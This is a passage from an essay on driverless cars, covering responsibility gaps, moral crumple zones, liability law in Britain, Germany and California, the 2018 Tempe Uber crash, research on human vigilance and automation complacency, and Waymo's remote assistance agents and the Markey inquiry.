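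De Jong objects that the answers may point to different people. Suppose someone's driverless car crashes on the way to the grocery shop. The owner chose the shop and the manufacturer's software chose the route, but the two were hardly working as a team, and neither seems responsible for the crash. Different firms may also have written different parts of the software. De Jong doubts that anyone can work out who is responsible for what, or that many small portions of blame would add up to the right amount.

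This is a bigger problem for private cars than for taxis, because a taxi company does much of what an owner and a manufacturer would otherwise divide between them. The problem returns inside the company, where hundreds of people have each contributed something. But people can be responsible even when it is difficult to identify them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes this point with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's designers had also made mistakes. Several people were responsible, and it was hard to decide how responsible each of them was. A true gap in responsibility would be a case in which everybody had done their job properly. The tracing condition is useful because it requires a company to decide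 in advance who must understand the cars' limits and answer for them.

A government could go further and assign responsibility by rule. Danaher discusses a proposal to treat senior managers like military commanders, who can be held responsible for crimes their troops commit. Managers would know the terms before they released a car, and would have a strong reason to be careful. As a warning, Danaher cites Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the United States executed for atrocities in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and he allegedly didn't know what his troops were doing. A rule that always holds someone responsible will sometimes punish an innocent person. This is a good reason to use such a rule only to decide who pays and who loses a licence, and to require proof of personal fault before anybody goes to prison.

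### Whether the gap is new, and whether it is bad

Some philosophers think this worry is overblown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2026) lists Daniel Tigard and Peter Königs among the sceptics, and leaves open whether AI systems challenge our ways of allocating responsibility or only cause temporary confusion.

Tigard argued in 2021 that technology creates no special gap in responsibility, because holding someone responsible isn't one fixed procedure. We ask people to explain themselves, make amends and change, and we adjust these practices when new cases come up. The taxi company can do all of this for the woman by showing her what the sensors recorded, apologising, paying her and fixing the software. But it may not be able to give her a person who deserves her resentment, so Tigard's reply narrows the gap without quite closing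 it.

In 2022, Königs asked those who believe in responsibility gaps to say exactly when one occurs and why it would matter. Both are fair questions. If an ordinary car's brakes failed because of a flaw that no inspection could have found, and the car broke the woman's hip, most of us would call it an accident and look after her. It isn't obvious why an undetectable flaw in software should trouble us more.

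One possible answer is that brakes seldom fail like that, whereas a large fleet would routinely injure people with nobody to blame. Sparrow relies on a similar distinction when he accepts that accidents happen in war but objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. On the road, though, we have to compare this harm with the deaths that human drivers cause. A drunk driver who kills someone is clearly responsible, but it would be perverse to prefer ten such deaths to one for which nobody is responsible.

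The Cambridge chapter argues that even a real responsibility gap needn't be a moral disaster. We hold people responsible partly to prevent a repetition, and engineers can often do that by repairing the software. We also do it to affirm that the victim mattered, and a funeral can do that even when there is nobody to blame. The argument about repair is persuasive as long as somebody has a reason to pay for it, and penalties can provide that reason. The argument about funerals is less convincing, because a funeral requires nothing of the company, and relatives usually want some acknowledgement from the people whose car it was.

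By 2022 Danaher had come to think that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Sometimes every available choice wrongs somebody, and whoever has to choose carries the guilt. Handing the decision to a machine can spare people that burden, though he recognises that doing so has drawbacks. This argument might apply to a taxi that can't avoid hitting either a cyclist or a pedestrian. It doesn't apply to the woman at dusk, because the car detected her too late and nobody faced a tragic choice. A company would also have an obvious interest in describing its ordinary failures as tragic choices.

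Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that we should worry about *control gaps* rather than gaps in blame. A control gap exists when a machine controls its own behaviour too poorly to keep the risk at an acceptable level. On their view, no blame is missing when a machine causes harm, because either nobody is to blame or someone further back is, such as a designer, a manufacturer or a regulator. In the woman's case, we should ask whether the car was good enough at detecting pedestrians in poor light to be on that street. If it was, she suffered an accident, and if it wasn't, the people who allowed it there are to blame and we can try to find them.

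This is probably the best reply, because it replaces a puzzle about blame with a question that engineers and investigators can examine. It depends on someone having set an acceptable level of risk. The company shouldn't set that level alone, because bystanders should have a say.

### Moral crumple zones

The quickest way to fill a responsibility gap is to make a person responsible for the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where the human closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the human similarly protects the system's reputation and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot had switched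 itself off in bad weather, and the pilots, who had to recover from a situation they didn't understand, received much of the blame.

Drivers of partly automated cars are in a similar position. According to *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026), they remain legally and morally responsible for the car but often lack the training, information and control needed to prevent its mistakes. Names such as "Autopilot" suggest that the car needs less supervision than it does. Mukherjee and colleagues also cite research in which people blamed drivers for crashes that the drivers could do little to prevent. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber.

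If monitors can't do much, requiring them is worse than useless. The woman with the broken hip would have someone to hold responsible, but that person would be an employee who had perhaps a second to react, and convicting that employee would be the defamation that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin describe. The company would have less reason to fix the software, since its lawyers could blame the person at the wheel. Monitors can also hide faults. Mukherjee and colleagues review interviews with 26 safety drivers who had learned to brake or take over early to make up for defective software. These workarounds can make a system look more reliable than it is.

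None of this is an argument against having a monitor who has the time, training and authority to prevent crashes. Whether it is fair to hold the driver of the London taxi legally responsible depends on how often a competent person in that seat could stop the car from hitting someone.

### How the law fills the gap

Legislators can decide who must pay for the harm and who must keep the cars safe without deciding who deserves blame, so they don't have to wait for philosophers to agree.

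If the taxi had hit the woman in Britain while lawfully driving itself, a 2018 Act would have required its insurer to compensate her without her having to prove that anyone had been careless. The insurer could then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer, and she wouldn't need to be involved.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes companies responsible for how self-driving vehicles drive. Its authorisation scheme, which is not yet running, requires each vehicle to have an *authorised self-driving entity*, typically the manufacturer or software developer, which must keep it driving safely and legally. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator also has duties. The government can fine either company, order it to change what it does, or withdraw its permission. A user-in-charge who sits in the car can't be prosecuted for how it drives itself,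 but can lose that immunity if they haven't taken over when a transition demand runs out. The immunity prevents one kind of moral crumple zone, since the person in the seat can't be guilty of speeding when the software was driving.

The Act also creates crimes, but they concern honesty. A company commits an offence if it gives the authorities false or misleading safety information or withholds information it should have disclosed, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. So if the woman's taxi hit her because of a weakness the company had concealed, someone could be guilty of a crime, but probably not if the company had been open about its cars and had not known of the weakness.

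German law makes a vehicle's *holder* strictly liable for injuries that the vehicle causes in operation, except in cases of force majeure. The holder is the person or company that keeps the vehicle for their own use and bears its costs. The same rule already applied to ordinary cars, but for automated driving, legislators doubled the maximum liability for deaths and injuries to €10 million. A robotaxi company that owns its fleet would be the holder and would have to pay. But German criminal law requires personal guilt, and German courts can't convict a company of a crime, though the authorities can fine one. After a crash that was nobody's fault, the holder would therefore generally have to pay, but nobody could be convicted.

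California's more basic problem was that police had nobody to ticket. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn and let it go because their forms were designed for human drivers. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer instead. The notice isn't a fine, but the company must pass it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can investigate and can restrict or suspend the company's permit. That could be a much heavier penalty than a traffic ticket, and it falls on the company, which can change how every car in its fleet drives. But the regulator has to be willing to act, and it may not penalize the company for a single illegal turn.

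An earlier case in San Francisco shows how the three kinds of responsibility can occur separately. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The human driver fled. Cruise reached a settlement with the woman, and California suspended the company's permits. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators that left out the dragging, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for the report, not for what the car did.

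## Whether human monitors make automated systems safer

A person at the wheel of the Cruise car in San Francisco would probably have realised that a woman was underneath it, and would not have pulled over with her there. Cases like this are a reason to have a human monitor, but the monitor has to be paying attention at the one moment in months when it matters, and may then have only a second or two to act. Psychologists began studying how well people stay alert for rare events in the 1940s.

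### Watching for something that hardly ever happens

During the Second World War, British radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed more signals the longer they were on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth designed an experiment to find out why and published the results in 1948. People sat for two hours watching a pointer step around a blank dial once a second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps instead of one, which happened twelve times each half-hour at irregular intervals. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that, even though they had no other task. The decline largely disappeared when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, or when someone told them each time whether they had caught the jump.

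Mackworth's volunteers had something to catch every two or three minutes. A safety driver in a good automated car may wait for weeks.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, observed in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, and then rely on a person to notice when the machine fails. They also leave that person the tasks they couldn't automate, which tend to be the hardest. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work to argue that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens.

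Bainbridge also worried that operators would lose their skills. People stay good at controlling a process by controlling it, so an expert who has only watched for a year may be out of practice. That expert then has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

Later studies partly support her. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, but without the automation many had trouble keeping track of where they were and what to do next. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one growth of the kind that can become cancer in 28.4%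 of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4%. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have changed too. Safety drivers who drive themselves home every evening stay in practice, so attention is probably the bigger problem for them.

Researchers call the failure to check a machine that usually works *automation complacency*. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied it in 1993 with volunteers who flew a simulated aircraft by hand while software monitored the engine gauges. When the software's reliability was constant, people caught about a third of its failures. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they caught about 82%. People whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures. This suggests that complacency comes partly from having something else to do, which in a self-driving car is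 usually using a phone.

### The crash in Tempe

The fullest account of the Uber crash of 18 March 2018 is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates accidents in the United States but doesn't assign legal blame. Its investigators had the car's data and a video of the operator, Rafaela Vasquez.

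The car, a modified Volvo, was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route at night, on a dry, lit road. It was traveling at about 44 mph when Elaine Herzberg, 49, began to push her bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
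| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, registers an unknown object, which the software treats as stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Label switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Label changes to bicycle; software soon predicts that it will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Label changes to unknown object, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
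| 1.2 | Label changes to bicycle, fully in the car's path; too late to steer around it; software holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Alarm sounds; software plans to slow down gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Takes the wheel |
| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |

Herzberg walked across the road for more than five seconds, but the software never predicted that she would keep walking, mainly because it kept changing its label for her. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. It also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

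Uber's software could brake hard in an emergency, although the usual summary is that Uber had left emergency braking out. If avoiding a crash required very hard braking, the software first waited for a second, in case it was a false alarm or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator to this delay. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash, and not if it could only reduce the speed of the impact.

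Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes might receive conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with that system on, assuming ideal sensors and using 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

Vasquez was therefore the last safeguard. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where, according to the NTSB, she had put her phone. The phone was streaming a television programme for the whole trip. On the first lap, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react, and would probably have avoided the crash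 or made it less severe.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. It also cited Herzberg's crossing where she did, while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. Uber had put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. Other operators also found the job difficult. Although Uber seldom looked at the footage from the camera pointed at each operator, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phones between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed half of them.

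According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020 but declined to charge Uber, which had settled with Herzberg's family. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyers disputed part of the NTSB's account. According to Newsday (2023), they said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a second phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

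*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* raises the question of whether anyone could respond instantly in such a situation. By NTSB's timings, Vasquez needed to be watching the road but didn't need to respond instantly. She therefore had some real power to prevent the death, which makes her an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone. It is harder to say whether Uber could expect a person to keep watching after more than seventy laps of the same route. NTSB reviewed research on how well people monitor automation for failures and concluded that "humans are very poor at this task". It also noted that people get worse at it as failures become rarer.

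### Taking over in time

Even a person who is willing to take over needs time. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control of an automated car. The average was 2.7 seconds, during which a car going 45 mph travels about 180 feet. Averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. People were faster in an emergency and slower when they were holding a phone.

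Drivers also need time to drive well after they take the wheel. In a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), they took 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily. That may be acceptable when a level 3 car gives plenty of warning that it is coming to the end of a motorway, but it is much too long when a lorry has stopped ahead.

Most of these experiments measured how people respond to a request to take over, but a silent failure comes without one. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) tested such a failure on a track, with real cars and 76 drivers. Each supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for half an hour and then headed straight for an obstacle. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 crashed despite having seen the obstacle. They seem to have expected the car to deal with it.

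This result suggests a camera that checks where drivers are looking would not be enough to fix the problem. Such a camera might well have saved Herzberg, since Vasquez was not watching the road, but it would not have helped those 21 drivers, who already had their eyes on the road and trusted the car too much.

### Ordinary drivers as monitors

Millions of people already supervise automation without any training, in private cars with level 2 systems, which steer and keep their distance from the vehicle ahead. If a person and a machine together drove better than a person alone, insurers should have noticed by now. HLDI (2019), a data institute that American insurers fund, initially took early insurance claims for cars with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist as evidence that the system was preventing crashes.

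The effect didn't last. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024), HLDI's sister organisation, described two later studies of Nissan and BMW cars. In the first, HLDI found that Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, and that adding ProPILOT Assist did not reduce claims further. A weakness of claims data is that they include scrapes in car parks, where nobody uses the system.

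Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared police-reported crashes in 17 states, looking only at the kinds of crash that partial automation might prevent. Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist ran into the vehicle ahead 62% less often than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, while Rogues with only warnings and emergency braking did so 49% less often. But ProPILOT Assist may not have caused the extra reduction, which was just as large on slow roads, where people seldom switch the system on. The advantage was also largest in the dark, which headlights might explain, since Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good ones. BMWs with partial automation showed no significant benefit from it.

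Neither study recorded whether the system was on at the time of a crash, and the cars were between five and eleven years old. The studies also compare supervised automation with ordinary driving, so they don't show how much worse a level 2 system would be with no supervisor. It would presumably drive very badly, because nobody designed it to drive alone. But the studies undermine the hope that a person and a machine will catch each other's mistakes. With emergency braking, which clearly prevents crashes, the person drives instead and the machine monitors. The machine can do this continuously without getting bored.

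Drivers' habits probably explain part of the disappointing result. IIHS lent people cars for a month, and Reuters' *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024) reports that they were more likely to check their phones or eat a sandwich with the automation on. Some easily got around the rules meant to keep them attentive. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that in two of the three groups driving Volvos, people were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first, as we'd expect if they were learning to trust the car. These findings don't prove that the automation caused the distraction, because drivers may choose to switch it on when they want to do something else.

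Names and marketing may also affect whether drivers treat a system as self-driving. In a survey reported in IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), 53% of regular users of Cadillac's Super Cruise and 42% of regular users of Tesla's Autopilot were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 12% of regular ProPILOT Assist users, though all three systems need constant supervision.

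### When a monitor does more harm than good

Suppose an automated system makes *e* dangerous errors per million miles. A human monitor catches a share *c* of them but adds *i* errors per million miles, for instance by grabbing the wheel when the car was about to do the right thing. The total with the monitor is (1 − *c*) × *e* + *i*, so monitoring reduces errors only if the monitor catches more than it adds (*c* × *e* > *i*).

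Early in testing, the system might make 10 errors per million miles. If the monitor catches half of them and causes one more, the total falls from 10 to 6. A few years later, engineers might have cut the system's errors to one per million miles. If the monitor now has so little to do that they catch only a fifth of the errors, and they still cause one, the total rises from 1 to 1.8.

Complacency makes the second case worse but doesn't fully explain it. If the monitor still caught half the errors, the total would be 1.5 per million miles, higher than with no monitor. Even an attentive monitor who catches half the errors and adds one per million miles will add more errors than they prevent once the system makes fewer than two per million miles.

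The example's biggest fault is that it counts every error as equal. In the second case, the monitor prevents 0.2 errors per million miles and adds one. If the prevented errors are more than five times as harmful as the added ones, the monitor still makes the street safer. For example, a monitor who dents several parked cars but saves one pedestrian is worth having. This matters for the shared and silent faults that worry supporters of human monitoring, because those faults might be rare and very harmful.

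A single value for *c* also doesn't distinguish slow failures from sudden ones. The errors that monitors add can be hard to count. The NTSB describes an earlier case in which an Uber operator hit a parked car while steering away from an oncoming car that had entered the lane. Whether the operator added a crash or replaced a severe one with a minor one depends on what the software would have done.

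The example also assumes that the machine's errors don't depend on the monitor, but the Tempe crash suggests that they do. Because Uber expected a person to brake, it could accept software that delayed braking. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, let the software brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact, and turned Volvo's system back on. In Uber's simulation with software from six months later, the car began to brake more than four seconds before the point of impact and missed Herzberg. Uber could have made some of these changes before the crash, and might have felt more pressure to do so without an operator to rely on.

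### Monitors who prevent crashes

The best evidence for monitors comes from Waymo. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers about 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it with a trained operator at the wheel. The cars were in 18 actual collisions or minor contacts. Each time an operator took over, engineers simulated what would have happened otherwise, and the simulations predicted another 29 collisions or minor contacts.

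If the simulations were right, the operators prevented 29 of 47 contacts, or about 62%. The paper doesn't establish how many contacts the operators caused, but even if they caused all 18 that actually happened, they would still have prevented more than they caused. Without operators, the system would have had nearly eight contacts per million miles, close to the rate in the first case of the invented example, where monitoring helps.

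Waymo ran the simulations itself, and many of the contacts would have been trivial. But the result is much better than we would expect from the research on complacency, probably because the operators were paid and trained, and the software still made enough mistakes to keep them alert.

Waymo's cars would not necessarily be safer with operators today. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined about 50 million miles that the cars drove between 2021 and 2024 with nobody at the wheel. They found 64 crashes serious enough that a reasonable person might have reported them to the police. They judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor to five of these and possibly to another five, or at most 0.2 per million miles. To reduce the total, a monitor who prevented half of those ten would have to cause fewer than one serious crash per ten million miles, which is a lot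 to ask of any human driver. A monitor might also prevent some crashes that are mainly other people's fault, though probably few in which somebody hits a stationary car from behind.

A direct comparison of crash rates with and without human supervision would be better. Teoh and colleagues counted another 25 crashes of similar severity in which Waymo's cars were not driverless, but Waymo publishes only its driverless miles, so nobody outside the company can compare the two rates. They want regulators to make companies report supervised and driverless miles separately.

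Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin shows that having a monitor doesn't guarantee a good safety record. The service began in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars and reported 14 crashes in its first eight months (Bloomberg Law, 2026). Fortune (2026) estimates that the cars drove about 800,000 miles, or one crash every 57,000 miles, and that average drivers would have had two to four crashes over the same distance. The comparison is rough because people report only about half of their crashes to the police. We also don't know how many crashes the monitors prevented, so the record could reflect poor monitoring or cars that would have crashed much more often without it.

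Companies can make monitoring easier. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also installed a camera that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. Carmakers have been slower to do this. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* describes tests in which engineers covered the cameras, hid the driver's face and put a phone-sized block of foam in the driver's hands. None of the 14 systems responded correctly every time.

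Another approach is to give people something to do. Some cars switch off lane centring as soon as the driver steers, while others let the driver steer a little and keep helping. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* is based on a survey of what owners said they would do. The simulator study by George and colleagues also supports shared steering, since drivers reacted faster when they shared it with the software. But those drivers expected failures, and each trial lasted less than two minutes, so nobody had time to become complacent.

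Airports get around this problem by using X-ray machines that sometimes insert a fake weapon into the image of a real bag, so that screeners have something to find and learn at once whether they found it. This is a modern version of Mackworth's remedy. A car company can't stage fake hazards on public roads, but it could rotate its operators through a simulator where the software fails often.

### People who check a computer's decisions

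Research on AI that gives advice has reached similar conclusions. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Whether the combination helped depended a lot on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In one experiment, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People seem to know when to overrule the AI only if they are better at the task than it is.

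This supports the worry about *i*, the errors that a monitor adds to a good machine. But most of these experiments differ from monitoring a driverless car, because a person decided every case after seeing the AI's suggestion, whereas a safety driver does nothing on nearly every mile. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters.

The legal scholar Ben Green (2022) thinks governments have ignored such evidence. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms officials use, for example to assess defendants or welfare claims. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them. Officials defer to bad advice, override good advice and often can't tell which is which. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm,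 and lets the agency and the vendor blame the person who was supposed to catch its mistakes.

Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and to submit both to public review. He doesn't conclude that agencies should simply remove the people. His cases concern judgements about people, where it is often unclear what counts as a mistake, so someone may be better at spotting a car about to hit a wall than those cases suggest. His demand for evidence suits cars well, because a crash is easy to recognise and the cars record what happens. It would apply equally to a regulator that wants to keep safety drivers and to a company that wants to remove them.

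## What people still do for driverless cars

Every American robotaxi company has remote staff who can help a car that gets stuck. In February 2026, Waymo told a Senate hearing that some of its staff work in the Philippines, and reporters began asking whether people overseas were driving the cars. If remote staff do drive the cars, or watch the road so they can step in, the cars are not operating independently.

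The companies distinguish two jobs. In *remote driving*, a person steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle from a distance. In *remote assistance*, a person gives advice, usually when the vehicle requests it, and the vehicle keeps driving itself. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares the assistants for Aurora's driverless lorries to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers. A dispatcher may tell a driver that a road is closed, but the driver still has to look before turning.

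### One request, step by step

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that meets roadworks with cones in an unusual pattern. The software can't tell which lane they close, so it sends a question to a pool of agents, and the system passes it to one certified for that kind of request. No agent has to notice the roadworks first. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey, the software also sends questions as an extra check when it could confidently carry on. Some questions, such as whether the cabin is clean, have little to do with driving.

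The agent sees live pictures from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional image of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video. Usually the agent only answers the question, in this case by confirming which lane the cones close. In harder cases the agent can ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path, such as one onto a private driveway that the car would normally avoid.

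Meanwhile the software keeps driving, or waits if the car has already stopped. Waymo told Markey that in the vast majority of cases the software resolves the question before anyone replies. Answers arrive within seconds on average, and the software compares each one with what the sensors now detect and can reject it. In one of Waymo's videos, an agent proposes a path and the car waits because a cyclist is about to cross it. After replying, the agent returns to the pool and may help a different car next. If the car still can't continue, a roadside crew collects it.

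Waymo doesn't design the requests to prevent imminent crashes. Braking and swerving are up to the software.

Agents do more after something has gone wrong. When a Waymo car hit a schoolchild, who reported minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. Sometimes a person nearby has to help. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer in Austin who had to get into a Waymo car during a shooting and drive it into a car park. He took nearly a minute to switch off the driving system and move the car while talking to Waymo.

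### Seventy agents for three thousand cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. Some of those cars are parked or charging, so distance driven gives a better estimate of each agent's load. The fleet drives over four million miles a week, which is about 24,000 miles an hour, or 340 for each agent on duty. If the cars average 15 mph, each agent would have to watch about 23 moving cars at once. Nobody can watch 23 streets well enough to brake for a child, so the figures support Waymo's statement that its agents do not continuously monitor the cars.

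The ratio of agents to cars doesn't show that the cars seldom need help. If a request takes an agent 30 seconds, one agent can handle 120 an hour, and 70 agents could just about keep up with a fleet of cars that each needed an answer every three miles. With the same ratio, the agents could also be mostly idle.

Waymo gives the median one-way delay between car and agent as about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. At 30 mph, a car travels 11 feet in 250 milliseconds. That lag would matter a great deal if someone were steering from the Philippines, but it matters much less when an agent spends several seconds looking at cones before answering. The scene can change during those seconds wherever the agent sits, so the software's check on the answer is more important than the extra tenth of a second. The medians also don't show how long the worst delays are.

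### What seven companies kept to themselves

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, asking among other things how often remote staff help their vehicles. All seven refused to answer that question, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Waymo argued that the figure would help its competitors, and that a count of requests reveals little because the software resolves most of them on its own. The second argument has some merit, since a car that never requests help may drive very well or may fail to detect when it needs it. Koopman, in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, warns that tracking the number of requests can make cars less safe if it pressures engineers to reduce that number.

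But Markey had also asked how often a person's input changed what the vehicle was going to do. That figure would be a much better measure of how much the cars depend on people, because it would leave out the requests that made no difference. The companies withheld it too. Motional did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. This suggests that its software has become better at getting around them, but without the totals nobody outside Motional can tell whether its cars need less help overall.

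The companies that gave average one-way delays reported between 100 and at least 300 milliseconds, and no federal rule limits them. Waymo was the only one with agents overseas. They make up about half its agents and must have a Philippine driving licence but don't need an American one. Markey's office considers this a serious risk because road rules differ between countries. Waymo says it trains these agents on local American rules and reserves the most complex tasks for staff in the United States. The obvious way to settle the disagreement would be to compare the two groups' error rates, but neither side has published them.

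### The wrong answer in Austin

An agent in Michigan made the best-documented mistake. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three other vehicles drove past the bus.

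A Waymo car sent a human agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for a reply, a fourth vehicle passed the bus. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, followed by the vehicle behind it. There was no crash, according to the NTSB's preliminary account. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled its software over similar incidents.

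The car had behaved correctly until a human agent gave it wrong advice, which counts as an added error in the earlier arithmetic about monitors. Five other vehicles illegally passed the same bus, so people on the spot were no more reliable.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, and his office thinks this case casts doubt on that claim. Software can compare a proposed path with what its sensors detect and wait for a cyclist to clear it. The case suggests that this safeguard is weaker when the software asks for help because it can't tell what the sensors are detecting, since it then has much less to check the answer against. Waymo could reduce the risk, perhaps by having a second agent confirm each "No", because a mistaken "No" can send a car past children who are crossing, while a mistaken "Yes" causes only a short wait.

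### Advice or driving

Koopman describes an earlier mistake in San Francisco, where a remote assistant told a Waymo car that a red light was green. The car entered the junction and had a mishap with a vehicle that had the right of way, though nobody was seriously hurt. We would normally call the person who decides to go through a red light the driver. Koopman therefore thinks that anyone whose input can directly cause a crash is in some sense a driver, and that all current remote assistance involving vehicle movement should probably count as driving.

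Waymo says its agents give advice and the software stays in control. Koopman examines the company's Senate testimony phrase by phrase in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*. Waymo said that the vehicle is always "in charge" of the driving task, but someone else can still do part of a task that the vehicle is in charge of. Waymo also called an agent's answer "one additional input". Koopman points out that the accelerator pedal in a modern car is also one computer input among many.

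These are good replies to the testimony, but they don't make the agent a driver in the sense that matters for independent operation. If a driver asks a passenger whether the road is clear on the left, hears "yes", and pulls out in front of a van, the passenger has contributed to the crash and may deserve some of the blame. But the passenger wasn't driving, and wasn't watching the road for the rest of the trip.

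Koopman also suggests that a Waymo car might drop to level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it asks for help, and then return to level 4. That doesn't fit Waymo's description, in which the agent looks at the cones and leaves the software to brake for pedestrians. A level 2 driver has to supervise the whole time. If the car did drop to level 2 during a request, nobody would be supervising it, which would be worse than what either Koopman or Waymo believes happens.

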